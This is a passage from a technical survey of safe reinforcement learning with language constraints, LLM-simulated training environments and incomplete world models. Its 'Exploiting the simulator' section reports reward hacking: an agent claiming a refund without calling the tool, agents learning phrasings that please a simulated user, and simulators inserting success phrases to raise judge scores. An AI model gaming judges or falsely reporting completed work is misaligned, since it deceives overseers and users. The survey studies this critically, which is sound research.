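The POLCO agent has two parts. The first is an interpreter, a network that receives the sentence and the agent's view and produces a mask, a 7 by 7 grid with a 1 in every forbidden cell and a 0 elsewhere. The interpreter also predicts the limit h_C. For sequential constraints, it has a memory of where the agent has been, so the water cells can change from 0 to 1 once the agent has walked on grass. The second part is a policy network, which receives the view, the mask, the limit and a running count of the cost, and chooses a move. The agent can obey two sentences at once by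 adding their masks, without retraining.

The researchers first trained the interpreter on 5,000 episodes of random moves, with the game's true costs as labels. They then trained the policy for 25 million steps using the interpreter's predicted costs. The training algorithm alternates between changing the policy to earn more reward and moving it back to a nearby policy that satisfies the constraint.

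Yang and colleagues tested the agent on a task in which the key was worth −3 instead of 3, using 197 new sentences that reworded constraints from training. The agent kept learning from rewards but received no penalties for violations. They report up to 11 times as much reward as existing approaches and up to 1.8 times fewer violations. These are the most favourable ratios, and the ratio of 11 may only mean that the other agent earned almost nothing. The more useful comparison is with a network that received the sentence and the view together and never produced a mask. It trained with the same constrained algorithm, but in the new task it violated the constraints more and mostly failed to improve its reward. A separate interpreter therefore seems to help an agent apply its understanding of a constraint to a new task.

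A low number of violations can be misleading on its own. In the robot version, an agent that acted at random had few violations because the random forces hardly moved it.

### Language models as judges

POLCO's interpreter had to learn English from labelled examples of forbidden cells. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, replaced it with two models that already knew the language. GPT-3.5 first condenses a rambling constraint into a plain prohibition, and a smaller model related to BERT turns this into a vector h_c. A program then uses templates to describe in words what the agent has just done, and the smaller model turns this description into a vector h_o. The predicted cost is

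ĉ = 1 if cos(h_c, h_o) > T, and 0 otherwise.

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. T is a threshold, set to 0.4 in the grid. "Do not step on lava" and "the agent steps on lava" should have similar vectors, so the step would count as a violation.

The researchers also trained the smaller model on pairs of constraints, so that two sentences forbidding the same thing would have similar vectors. Afterwards it detected 98.0% of violations, up from 86.6%, and about one in ten of its alarms was false. On a map covered in lava except for one winding path, condensing the constraints reduced the agent's average violations per episode from 6.8 to 3.2.

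In some tasks, agents trained on these predictions had fewer violations than agents trained on the true costs. Lou and colleagues suspect that false alarms taught the agents to avoid actions that were safe but close to a hazard. The planning agent Reader similarly benefited from overestimating the risk of bumping into monsters.

This method needs no true costs, but someone has to write the templates and give the program access to what is in each cell. A robot with a camera would first have to recognise the lava. The method also evaluates each moment separately, so it cannot detect whether the agent walked on grass before it reached the water.

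### Constraints on a whole episode

*From Text to Trajectory* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares each sentence with everything the agent has done so far. Its method, TTCT, uses one network to turn the states and actions up to step t into a vector Hₜ, and BERT to turn the sentence into a vector L. Each training example pairs a recorded episode with a sentence that the agent violates at the last step, T. Training makes H_T similar to L and makes the vectors for mismatched pairs less similar. It also makes L less similar to the vectors for earlier steps of the same episode, when the agent had not yet broken the rule.

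Knowing when the agent broke a rule doesn't settle which actions were to blame. Suppose the agent has 20 health points and loses 3 for each step on lava and 2 for each step on grass. If it steps on lava six times and then on grass once, the step on grass kills it, but the lava did most of the damage. TTCT therefore predicts a total cost Ĉ for the sentence and divides it among the steps before the violation by minimising

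(ĉ₁ + ĉ₂ + … + ĉ_T₋₁ − Ĉ)².

In an example with a similar constraint, stepping on lava had a higher cost than stepping on grass, and both costs rose as the agent's health ran low.

The researchers combined TTCT with three standard algorithms for constrained learning and compared TTCT's costs with those from hand-written programs that checked for violations. Each episode ended at the first violation, and the table gives the share of episodes that ended this way.

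| Task | Algorithm | Costs from TTCT | Hand-written costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | PPO-Lagrangian | 28% | 61% |
| Grid | CPPO-PID | 28% | 40% |
| Grid | FOCOPS | 48% | 58% |
| Robot | PPO-Lagrangian | 19% | 26% |
| Robot | CPPO-PID | 11% | 35% |
| Robot | FOCOPS | 10% | 41% |

Rewards were about the same in most of these comparisons. An agent that ignored the constraints violated them in 88% of grid episodes and 32% of robot episodes.

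The hand-written programs are always right about whether the agent has broken a rule, whereas about one in five of the violations TTCT reports is false. TTCT's advantage probably comes from the costs it assigns to earlier steps, since violations rose in five of the six cases when the researchers removed those costs. Even so, the best grid agents broke the rule in more than a quarter of episodes.

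In *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) try to remove the need for anyone to state the constraint by inferring it from good and bad demonstrations. Their method reduced violations in a small text-based grid world after the danger zones moved. But one of their examples of a bad demonstration is a player who drinks poison and dies. If the danger were real, collecting such demonstrations would involve the harm that a written warning could prevent.

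### Why a prohibition needs a description

In HazardWorld, an agent that chooses to move left always moves left, so it can avoid the lava if it knows which cells are forbidden. On a slippery floor, it would also need to know how the floor affects its movement, which the instruction "Do not touch the lava" doesn't describe.

An equation from control theory separates the two kinds of information. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, define a function h(s) that is negative in states that violate the constraint, and write f(s,a) for the state that follows action a. The safety value of a state is

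V(s) = min{h(s), max over a of V(f(s,a))}.

This is the lowest h that the agent will reach from s if it acts as safely as it can. The constraint determines h, and the dynamics determine f.

Suppose h is the distance to the lava in metres, counted as negative beyond the edge, and a robot 2 metres away is rolling towards it. On a dry floor the robot needs 1 metre to brake, so it stops 1 metre short of the edge and V is 1. On a wet floor it needs 3 metres, so it ends up 1 metre past the edge and V is −1. The constraint and the robot's position are the same in both cases. A robot that has the constraint but no information that the floor is wet will classify its position as safe when it is already too late to brake.

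A description without a constraint can fail too. A delivery robot told that the floor is wet may correctly predict that it will slide into a vase, but it has no reason to slow down if its reward depends only on the number of parcels it delivers. A warning like "yellow kills you" supplies both a description and a constraint, because it states what happens on contact and gives anyone who wants to stay alive a reason to avoid yellow. Players in Colas and colleagues' games died 37% to 67% less often after such warnings.

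According to *From Words to Safety* (2025), most methods for using language in robotics treat safety as one cost among others or leave it out. The paper instead converts instructions for a moving robot into explicit constraints that a safety filter enforces. A filter checks each action before the robot carries it out, so it can offer stronger protection than a limit on the average cost. But guarantees from shields, which block unsafe actions in this way, depend on a valid model of the dynamics, according to *Physical AI*.

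Tabbara and colleagues trained a single filter that accepts different constraints stated in words, such as "avoid the milk box". An ordinary controller proposes an action for a simulated robot arm, and the filter estimates the safety value of taking that action and then acting as safely as possible. If the estimate is too low, the filter samples other actions and, from those with a high enough estimate, picks the one closest to the original. The filter learned the dynamics by practicing in simulation, without a written description of them.

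In one task, the arm had to move a block without hitting the named objects. With camera images as input, the filter reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 76% to 46%, but the arm completed the task only 40% of the time, down from 100% without the filter. In a second task, wiping a table, collisions fell modestly, from 84% to 72%, while the share of dirt that the arm wiped away fell sharply, from 62% to 6%.

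The filter responded to the wording of the constraint. In the block-moving task, when the controller steered the arm towards an object, the arm touched that object 26% of the time if the constraint named it and 74% of the time otherwise. Most of this difference disappeared for objects that weren't in the filter's training, where the figures were 52% and 60%.

The researchers had to compute h from the simulator's exact object positions because the vision-language models they had hoped to use missed too many violations in images. The best of the eleven models, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected only 56.4% of violations, and several others detected almost none. Such a model would leave many gaps in the filter's training, however clear the wording of the constraint.

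People can also forget to state a constraint. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) describes a system that stores written safety rules and selects those that apply to the robot's task and surroundings. Because a fixed list can't cover every situation, the system adds rules when an inspection step identifies a new hazard, but the robot has no protection from that hazard until then.

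### When the violations happened

A trained agent that obeys every constraint may have violated them thousands of times while learning. The studies differ in what share of these violations they counted.

| System | Source of the training data | When the researchers counted violations |
|---|---|---|
| POLCO, Yang and colleagues | 5,000 random episodes, then the agent's own play | Throughout learning, and in the new task |
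| Language models as judges, Lou and colleagues | The agent's own play | Throughout learning |
| TTCT, Dong and colleagues | Recordings of random play, then the agent's own play | While the policy was learning, and in a final evaluation |
| Safety filter, Tabbara and colleagues | Practice in simulation | After training, in 50 scenes per task |

Yang and colleagues write that POLCO satisfied its constraints throughout training. They presumably mean the policy's training, since the agent moved at random during the 5,000 episodes in which it collected data for the interpreter. Their graphs include the violations from those episodes, so their count of violations is the most complete of the four.

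For TTCT, a program took each random recording and wrote a constraint that the recording violated. For example, if the agent had stepped on lava three times, the constraint could be "do not touch lava more than twice". This saves people a lot of labelling, but the agent still has to step on the lava, which does no harm in a simulator.

Lou and colleagues' agent needed no random recordings and had a fairly accurate judge from its first episode. But the judge's penalties, like those for hitting trees in Skiing, come only after the mistake. In all these methods, the agent must first learn to obey the words, so they protect it mainly in later tasks.

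### Reviewing a plan before the agent acts

An agent with a world model can imagine the results of its actions, so a person can spot some of its mistakes before it acts. Zhang and colleagues simulated this kind of review in MESSENGER, the game of messages, goals and enemies. Each agent had an untrained policy and a world model trained on other games. It was given a new game but not allowed to play it. Instead, it used its world model to imagine the game from start to finish, and this imagined game was its plan.

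A simulated supervisor then gave the agent the game's manual once, as feedback on how the environment works. An agent whose world model took no text could not use the manual. Next, an expert program corrected the agent's behaviour, either by naming the best action in each state of the agent's plan or by replacing the plan with its own. In the second case, the agent imitated the plans that would earn the most according to its world model. After this training, each agent played the real game 48 times. The results cover 30 games in each of the three settings, although one passage in the paper gives 10.

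| Expert's corrections | World model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best action in each state | No manual | 0.75 | −0.41 | −0.21 |
| Best action in each state | With manual | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| New plans, strong expert | No manual | 0.77 | −0.42 | −0.30 |
| New plans, strong expert | With manual | 1.18 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| New plans, weaker expert | No manual | 0.71 | −0.35 | −0.33 |
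| New plans, weaker expert | With manual | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

A win scores 1.5, and an agent that avoids everything scores 0. In the medium and hard settings, the agents without the manual averaged below 0, so they would have done better by touching nothing, even though an expert had corrected them. All the averages with the manual were positive, although the lowest, 0.13, is not clearly different from 0. The manual added between 0.46 and 0.83 points. Zhang and colleagues describe the reward in the hard setting as three to four times higher with the manual, but that can't be right because the scores without it are negative.

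Without the manual, the expert's corrections may have failed because the imagined games were wrong. If the world model wrongly represents the message as an enemy, the imagined game ends as soon as the player picks it up, and the expert cannot show how to deliver it. Correcting the model with a few sentences makes the expert's later corrections more useful.

The agents still failed often. An average of 0.62 means that the agent won at most 65% of its games, because no result scores below −1. The researchers didn't report how many of the other games ended in a collision with the enemy and how many ran out of time.

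The experiment also used far more supervision than the manual's three sentences. Each policy trained on 2,000 batches of the expert's examples, much more than a person could provide by commenting on plans. The strong expert that wrote new plans was a policy that had already explored the test game during 10,000 iterations of training.

No person looked at the plans. The supervisor provided the same manual whatever the plan contained, so the experiment measures how much the manual improves training in imagination. It doesn't test whether people would notice a dangerous plan or describe the problem in a way the model could use.

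A reviewer can see only what the world model predicts. If the model mistakes an enemy for the goal, the plan will show the player walking up to the enemy and winning, and someone who knows the game could easily spot the error. A hazard missing from the model is harder to notice. If the model has no information about a wet floor, the plan will show the robot stopping at the edge of the lava, and the reviewer has to remember that a real robot would slide.

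A reviewer could easily miss rare accidents even if the world model were perfect. The delivery robot that falls on 1% of its trips down a ramp would fall in only about one plan in a hundred. A written constraint such as "do not fall" could help, because a program could check hundreds of imagined trips and show the reviewer only those that violate it. But if the world model leaves out the possibility of falling, the program won't find any violations.

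## Training inside environments simulated from text

The world model in Zhang and colleagues' review experiment had to learn MESSENGER from about 100,000 recorded games before any agent could practise in it. A large language model has already learned from ordinary text how airlines, shops and phone apps tend to behave. Since 2025, several groups have given such a model a written specification and used it as the environment in which another model trains. Mistakes made during this training, such as cancelling the wrong booking, don't affect real customers.

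*OccuBench* (2026) specifies its environments entirely in text. Each has a set of rules, a list of two to ten tools that the agent can call, a starting state (such as a list of free rooms or a queue of patients) and a description of that state. A language model receives this text and generates the environment's response to every action. OccuBench uses these environments only to test agents.

### Simia

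Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, used simulated environments for training. Their system, Simia, is for agents that work by calling tools, such as a function that looks up a customer or adds a calendar entry. Its reinforcement learning works as follows:

1. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini receives the specification of every tool, the format of the environment's responses and one example of a completed task.
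2. The agent, a smaller language model, receives a task and calls a tool.
3. o4-mini generates the tool's output or an error message, taking into account everything that has happened so far.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the agent finishes or reaches 40 rounds.
5. o4-mini reviews the whole attempt and gives a reward of 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it didn't.
6. After 16 attempts at the task, training makes the actions from the successful attempts more likely.

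In one example, the agent asks for the details of a user called Nina Cho. The tool has no database, so the simulator makes up an email address, a date of birth and a payment card that fit the reservation it has already mentioned.

The tool specifications are a kind of manual, and developers usually have to write them anyway. Simia also needs recordings of completed tasks. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-5 and o4-mini expanded these recordings into many more simulated demonstrations for the agent to imitate. For office work, they turned 76 recordings into 30,000 demonstrations.

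Li and colleagues tested the agents on three benchmarks. On τ²-Bench, which covers customer service for an airline and a shop, simulated demonstrations raised Qwen2.5-32B's score from 36.9% to 58.9%. GPT-4o scored 54.2%, and o4-mini, one of the two models that generated the demonstrations, scored 63.2%. On three AgentBench tasks (operating a computer, shopping online and browsing the web), Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 32.8% to 42.6%.

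OfficeBench, where tasks involve programs such as Word, Excel and a calendar, provides the only comparison between reinforcement learning in simulation and in the real environment. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Tasks with two programs | Tasks with three programs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 10.9% |
| Simulated demonstrations | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Demonstrations, then practice in the real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
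| Demonstrations, then practice in simulation | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the demonstrations. Simulated practice had a small advantage over real practice, probably two or three tasks in each column, since most of the paper's OfficeBench scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 51 and 55.

Li and colleagues suggest that training in the simulator could work better than training in the real environment because its feedback was more informative. The real environment returned short, fixed error messages, while o4-mini's messages described the specific problem, for example that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break. These messages made the simulator a less accurate copy of the real environment, but they were part of the reason it was more useful for training.

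Simulation isn't free, either. With 16 attempts of up to 40 rounds each, one task can require 640 simulated responses.

### UI-Simulator

*LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents UI-Simulator, a system that simulates the screens of websites and phone apps. It uses GPT-4o-mini to predict each new screen in three steps. If someone types "sneakers" into a shop's search box, the model first writes a one-line overview, such as "a search results page for the keyword sneakers". It next drafts the page's contents in ordinary prose, then converts the draft into a structured list of buttons and text with a position for each. Fixed rules handle simple actions such as scrolling.

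A second copy of GPT-4o-mini explores these screens without a set task. Once it has done something coherent, it writes an instruction that would have led to those actions, and the instruction and actions become a training example for a smaller agent. A variant of UI-Simulator guides each prediction by first retrieving the most similar screen from a small collection of real screens from the test environment. Another version, UI-Simulator-Grow, concentrates on tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the agent.

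| Source of training examples | AndroidWorld (116 phone tasks) | WebArena (812 web tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2.3% |
| Real screens, same procedure | 4.7% or 9.1% | 4.3% |
| Simulated screens | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Simulated screens with retrieval | 12.9% | 6.4% |
| UI-Simulator-Grow with retrieval | 13.4% | 7.1% |

The agent completed about 10 more tasks on AndroidWorld, raising its success rate from 0% to 8.6%, which the paper rounds to 9%. Retrieval added about five. These agents are far too unreliable to use, but they started from small models released in 2024, and the gains would probably be different for a current model.

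Wang and colleagues report that simulated screens were better for training than a similar number of real ones. Their WebArena results clearly support this, but on AndroidWorld the higher of their two results for real screens slightly exceeds the result for plain simulation. Real screens had a practical disadvantage, since searching for a product the shop didn't stock led to an empty page, and some pages required a login. GPT-4o-mini could always generate a page full of results.

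UI-Simulator relies much less on written descriptions than Simia does. Its prompt contains a few examples of how screens change but no manual for the app, so GPT-4o-mini has to fill in the dynamics from its general knowledge. This should work for an ordinary online shop, but not for an app with an unusual rule, unless someone wrote the rule down or a retrieved screen showed it.

### Do the models follow the specification?

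Neither study measured how accurate its simulator was. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, did this for seven language models. Their benchmark has 400 commands from 167 small software environments, such as a booking system or a fund manager's records. For each command, the model receives the complete current state s and the source code of the tool. It then predicts the response ô and a list of changes to the state, Δ̂. The benchmark runs the real code to obtain the true response o and the true new state s', and scores two things:

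- Feedback Match is 1 if ô = o, and 0 otherwise.
- Config Match is 1 if applying the changes Δ̂ to s gives exactly s', and 0 otherwise.

Every model's Config Match was 99% or 100% when a command left the state unchanged, but between 10% and 23% when it changed the state. Overall scores ranged from 32.5% to 42.3%, rising only to between 39.0% and 43.5% when the models could reason at length before answering. Commands that changed more items were generally harder. The models predicted the new state correctly for 36% to 72% of commands that changed one item and for at most 4% of those that changed five. Some commands with even more changes were easier because the changes were repetitive, such as blocking out ten dates in a calendar.

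Models often left out side effects, and they usually omitted new records, such as log entries, that a command should have added. They also applied rules that did not exist. One command submitted three valid wildlife observations. Three models rejected them for "invalid" latitudes such as 38.75, and another labeled them duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart. DeepSeek-V3.2's output described a task as already complete when the state in its prompt listed it as in progress.

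The test is strict, sometimes unfairly. For example, one tool that checks a one-time password changes five items, including the time of the check. Qwen3.5 identified all five changes but failed because its time was 34 seconds off, although no model could have known the exact time without running the code. However, only about a quarter of the failures on commands with three or more changes involved values that a model couldn't have known.

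For four of the seven models, at least half of the failures on these larger commands came with a fully correct response. An agent would see "password verified" and could not tell that the simulated account was now in the wrong state. A code world model doesn't have this problem in the same form, because it stores the state and applies the same update every time.

If each state-changing command had an independent 23% chance of being simulated correctly, three in a row would be correct about 1% of the time. Yet practice in environments simulated by o4-mini improved agents' performance in real office software, probably because an agent can learn to use a calendar from plausible responses, even if they are inconsistent with one another. Accuracy matters more when the agent needs to learn about a specific danger. A model that omits log entries could also fail to remove a customer's invoices when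 the customer is deleted, and the agent would then have no reason to be careful about deleting customers.

### Exploiting the simulator

Training also pushes the agent towards the simulator's mistakes. Suppose J(π) is the true expected return of a policy π and ε(π) is the simulator's error for that policy. Training maximises

Ĵ(π) = J(π) + ε(π),

so it favours policies that the simulator overrates. Imagine that an agent can handle refunds properly, which works 60% of the time in reality and in simulation. It could also announce that the refund has gone through without calling the refund tool, which never works in reality. If the judge believes the announcement 70% of the time, training will favour the announcement. Errors that average out to zero across all policies don't help, because the agent ends up wherever the error is largest in its favour.

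Simia is vulnerable to this because o4-mini both simulates the environment and judges the outcome. If it wrongly accepts a faulty command, it will probably accept the result too. Li and colleagues' agents improved on the real OfficeBench, so they can't have depended heavily on such tricks, but they trained for only 64 steps.

*LOGIGEN* (2026) observed an agent exploiting a language model that simulated the user. With the model's temperature set to 0.1, which makes its wording very predictable, the agent earned higher training rewards, and earned them sooner, than at 1.0. But its real ability got worse, apparently because it had learned phrasings that reliably drew favourable replies. At 1.0, the simulated user's replies varied more and were harder to exploit.

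A simulator can exploit its own judge in the same way. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team trained language models to simulate software and used another language model to score their predictions. The simulators learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised their scores without improving the predictions. The team then based a tenth of the reward on checks run by a program and had the judge compare predictable content with the true output word for word.

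Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, reward their simulator for generating tasks that the agent completes about half the time, rather than for accuracy. The agent has most to learn from tasks of this difficulty. The reward is exp(−β(p̂ − 0.5)²), where p̂ is the share of attempts that succeed and β sets how quickly the reward falls as p̂ moves away from 0.5. Training with this simulator improved a 7-billion-parameter agent by up to 40.3 percentage points. This is a sensible way to build general skill, but the reward doesn't keep the tasks close to a particular environment or its hazards.

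### Robots in generated video

A robot can't practise with text responses alone because it acts on camera images. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, used Google DeepMind's video model Veo 2 to generate these images. They tested policies that had already been trained, so the simulator didn't reduce the robots' exploration during training. But the simulator can show that a policy is dangerous before anyone runs it near people.

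The researchers first fine-tuned Veo on recordings of robots. Given the current view from four cameras and the robot's next sequence of poses, the model generates the video that should follow. The policy receives the new images and chooses more movements, and the loop continues for eight seconds. People then watch the video and judge whether the robot succeeded.

Choromanski and colleagues compared these judgements with more than 1,600 trials on a real two-armed robot. The simulator ranked eight versions of the policy accurately but underestimated how often they succeeded. It also predicted that the policy would have more trouble picking up an unfamiliar object than coping with a different background or extra toys on the table, and the real trials confirmed this.

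To test safety, the researchers added hazards to the scene. An image-editing model changed a photograph of the table to match a written description, and another version of Veo generated matching views for the other cameras. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to select scenarios with a hazard that the policy could recognise only by combining the picture with the instruction. In one, a person's hand was near a red block and the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" In the generated video, the gripper touched the hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop while scissors were lying on it. When the researchers recreated both scenes with props, the real robot made the same mistakes.

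This convincingly demonstrates that generated video can expose a real danger without anyone getting hurt. But the paper gives examples and no rates, so it's unclear how many predicted accidents were false alarms or how many real ones the simulator would miss. Veo still has trouble with small objects and contact, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere. Many accidents also take longer than eight seconds to develop.

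The text in this system mostly changes what is in the scene. The video follows the robot's poses, and Veo learned to predict how things move from its training videos. Veo might show the robot slipping if someone added a puddle to the picture, but Choromanski and colleagues did not test whether a sentence about friction would change the motion correctly.

### Changing the rules in words

Newer models that simulate software do accept written changes to the dynamics. One instruction in *Qwen-AgentWorld* describes a computer with only 2 GB of free disk space, where a large download should finish but fail to unpack. The instruction states both the cause and the consequence, so this example doesn't test whether the model could have predicted the failure from the disk limit alone.

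The Qwen Team used such instructions to make practice harder, for example by making tools fail occasionally or return incomplete results. For web search, they also had the model simulate a fictional world, so that the agent had to search for answers instead of recalling them. Agents that practised under controlled conditions like these scored 50.3% on search tasks, compared with 45.6% for agents that practised with a live search engine. The simulator was trained on more than 10 million recordings of real environments, and it works well only with a detailed description of the starting state. Even then, the larger version scored 58.7 out of 100 for fidelity, barely ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3.

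Video models are less responsive to changes in the physics. *PhysEditWorld* (2026) requested falls under 0.25, 0.75 and 10 times normal gravity from an open video model, Wan2.2. The requested gravity made almost no difference to the motion, and the model scored 33.3% for ordering the three settings correctly. After further training on examples with different gravity, it scored 100%. These figures come from a single representative scene, so they show that a video model can learn to respond to requested gravity, but not how reliably it does so.

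In *MUNDO* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra uses photographs of a room to write a program that lists each object with its position, size, mass and friction. A user can then describe a change in words, and GPT-6 Astra edits the program. A conventional physics engine calculates the motion, and a video model only makes the result look like the original room, so the system is a code world model with realistic pictures. Luo and colleagues measured how closely the video followed the calculated motion, but did not train robots in these rooms.

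With such a system, "the floor is slippery" would change the friction for every object that slides across the floor. But the sentence doesn't specify how slippery the floor is, so GPT-6 Astra would have to choose a value. If a robot needs 1 metre to brake on the dry floor, it needs 2 metres with half the friction and 3 metres with a third. A robot that starts braking 2.5 metres from the top of a staircase would therefore stop safely in the first simulation and fall in the second.

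## When the description is incomplete or wrong

An agent that learns by trial and error eventually discovers that a floor is slippery, but one that relies on a description skips many of the trials that would have exposed a mistake, as did the players in Colas and colleagues' experiment who received a false warning about green blocks. An omission can do more harm than a false warning, because the agent may plan a route through a hazard that nobody mentioned.

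### One missing rule

In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Javier Aguilar Martín measured the damage from omitting a single rule. The game is the small chess variant that Lehrach and colleagues invented, with an added rule that if both generals are still alive after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. Without this rule, such a game is a draw. The rule decided 76 of 3,000 random games (2.5%), because random players usually lose a general early. In the paper's measurements, skilled players reached the limit in 28% to 43% of their games, so Aguilar Martín's estimate that the rule decides about half of them looks too high.

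A language model received the rules without this addition, along with records of about 40 random games, and wrote a program that a tree search could use for planning. When none of the recorded games ended by the missing rule, the program could predict every recorded move correctly. It was also over 98% accurate on the states its own planner later visited.

To isolate the effect of the omission, Aguilar Martín then used a handwritten program that was exact except for the missing rule. An agent planning with it won 40.4% of 2,400 games against an opponent with the full rules, counting a draw as half a win. An agent with the full rules won 49.5% against the same opponent. The incomplete program predicted a draw at the limit, so planning with it gave no value to finishing with more pieces. The states where this mattered made up less than 1% of those the agent visited, too few to noticeably lower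 the program's accuracy.

The language model's own programs did worse. Nine of 20 passed the test, and agents using those nine won 34.5% of their games, probably because the programs had other faults that the test didn't catch. When the model received the complete rules, all 20 programs passed and the agents won 47.1% of their games.

### The danger formula

Let r be the rule's rarity, meaning the probability that a random game triggers it, and let N be the number of random games in the test. As with falls on the ramp, the probability that all N games miss the rule is (1 − r)ᴺ. The play cost is the drop in win rate when a program without the rule goes into use. The expected damage is

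danger = play cost × (1 − r)ᴺ.

Getting this rule wrong lowers the win rate by 9.1 percentage points, and the rule comes up in 2.5% of random games. A test of 20 random games misses the rule 60% of the time, so the expected loss is about 5.5 points. A test of 100 games misses it 8% of the time, which reduces the expected loss to 0.7 points. If the rule came up in only one random game in 10,000, a test of 100 games would miss it 99% of the time, and the expected loss would be 9.0 points, almost the full 9.1.

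The chance of missing the rule can be calculated exactly if the games are independent, but how much missing it hurts play has to be measured. Aguilar Martín raised the move limit from 30 to 100 to make the rule rarer. The share of random games that reached the limit fell from 44% to 7%, while the share of skilled games stayed between 18% and 28%. The higher limit therefore made the rule harder to find in testing without making it much less important in play.

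Aguilar Martín designed this rule to be rare in random play and important in skilled play. None of six other candidate rules, five of them for Connect Four, was both. Those with a strong effect all appeared in at least 12% of random games. When the written rules were complete, programs that passed the test were also right, or very nearly right, in every position their planners reached. The experiment therefore shows that a program can pass its tests and still lose because the written rules omit something, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The problem may be worse in buildings than in board games, since a robot could easily meet a serious hazard only once in a thousand trips.

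### When examples contradict the description

The language models left out the rule not only when the sample of games never showed it, which made it impossible to learn from the sample, but also when the sample did show it. Aguilar Martín gave two GPT-5.4 models the incomplete rules and 40, 120 or 200 games, and supplied fresh games each time a model revised its program. All 120 resulting programs lacked the rule. The error messages had been cutting off before they displayed the correct result, so Aguilar Martín fixed them and tried 12 more times. All 12 programs still lacked the rule, although nine got almost everything else right.

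Targeted examples also failed. Neither model learned the rule from 54 real examples of it in action, and with 120 artificial positions, the accuracy of the larger model's program fell to 0.4%. Adding the rule to the written description solved the problem on the first attempt.

In a small extra test, Claude Sonnet found positions that contradicted its program but dismissed them on the grounds that the program "already matched the specification", which was incomplete.

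Models can sometimes infer a simpler rule from recordings, as Aguilar Martín (2026) found in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*. In one task, a simulated cart can collect a small reward on the left, but a wall blocks its way to a large one on the right. A planner whose program lacks the wall drives the cart right and keeps it pinned against the wall in every episode. When the recordings included contacts with this wall or with a similar stop on a pendulum, GPT-5 models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. Four of the failed programs contained a nonexistent barrier that their recordings couldn't rule out.

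The models failed in all 156 attempts when the missing rule covered a two-dimensional region, such as a disc that nothing can enter. In that environment, a planner without the rule did worse than random movement in all 100 comparisons. The planner headed for places where its program wrongly predicted a high reward, much as an agent exploits a faulty simulator.

### From no description to a full one

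*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) directly varied the amount of description. Its system, Pinductor, is for environments the agent can only partly observe. A language model receives ten demonstrations and a description, writes a program for the dynamics, and revises it to better explain the observations. A planner then uses the program, and the language model can revise it again after each of three episodes.

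The researchers compared four levels of description: no text, little more than the grid's size, that plus the layout and goal, and the full text. The table gives the average reward with no text and with the full text, alongside the reward for perfect play by an agent that can see everything.

| Task | No description | Full description | Perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 0.384 | 0.582 | 0.865 |
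| Four rooms | 0.130 | 0.433 | 0.639 |
| Lava | 0.000 | 0.594 | 0.727 |
| Unlock | 0.243 | 0.357 | 0.780 |

The results without a description come from only three runs per task, compared with ten for the full description. Some tasks were partly solvable from the demonstrations alone, while performance on others improved only once the description covered the layout or goal.

The description mattered most in Lava, where the agent has to pass through the only gap in a column of lava. Six and colleagues write that the agent without a description had no semantic cues, but they seem to have removed only the task description. The code template they print names the object types, including lava. If the template was still there, the word "lava" wasn't enough to make up for the missing description.

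Even the full description of a task called Block, in which a gripper moves along a row of stacks, doesn't specify what happens if the gripper tries to move past the end. None of the 780 demonstration steps include this move, so they fit both a program in which the gripper stops at the edge and one in which it reappears at the other end. By the end of the initial training, eight of ten runs had the correct rule and two had the wrong one. Three more adopted the wrong rule during play, and only one of those recovered. The agent used a wrong program in 11 of 30 test episodes and received no reward in any of them. With a correct program, it solved 95% of episodes.

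In Lava, by contrast, half the runs ended with a wrong program and still did nearly as well as the rest, averaging 0.457 against 0.514. In the faulty programs, lava blocks the agent like a wall, whereas in the real game the agent can step into it and the episode ends. Either way, the agent gains nothing by moving into lava, so the best route is the same. The error in Block did more harm because the planner took a shortcut that existed only in the faulty program.

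An error is harmless as long as it doesn't change which action looks best, but the same error can be dangerous in another environment. For example, a program that treats lava as a wall would predict that a robot sliding on a slippery floor stops safely at the lava's edge.

### What silence means

Descriptions never mention everything, so an agent has to decide what to infer when a description doesn't mention some object. Suppose that 20% of unfamiliar objects are dangerous, and that a source warns about 90% of the dangerous ones and, by mistake, 5% of the safe ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability of danger is

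- after a warning: (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.18 / 0.22, or about 82%
- after silence: (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.02 / 0.78, or about 2.6%

Silence is good evidence of safety here, but a 2.6% chance of danger may still be too high. If the robot loses 1 point by going around an object and 1,000 points in an accident, it should avoid any object with more than a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. The source would have to mention about 99.6% of dangers for silence to lower the probability that far. The risk also grows with the number of objects. If a building contains 100 objects that the source doesn't mention, and each independently has a 2.6% chance of being dangerous, there is a 93% chance that at least one is.

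This calculation assumes that the writer knew about every object. If the writer inspected only half of them, an omission lowers the probability of danger only to about 12%. An agent should therefore ask what the writer inspected before it treats an omission as evidence of safety.

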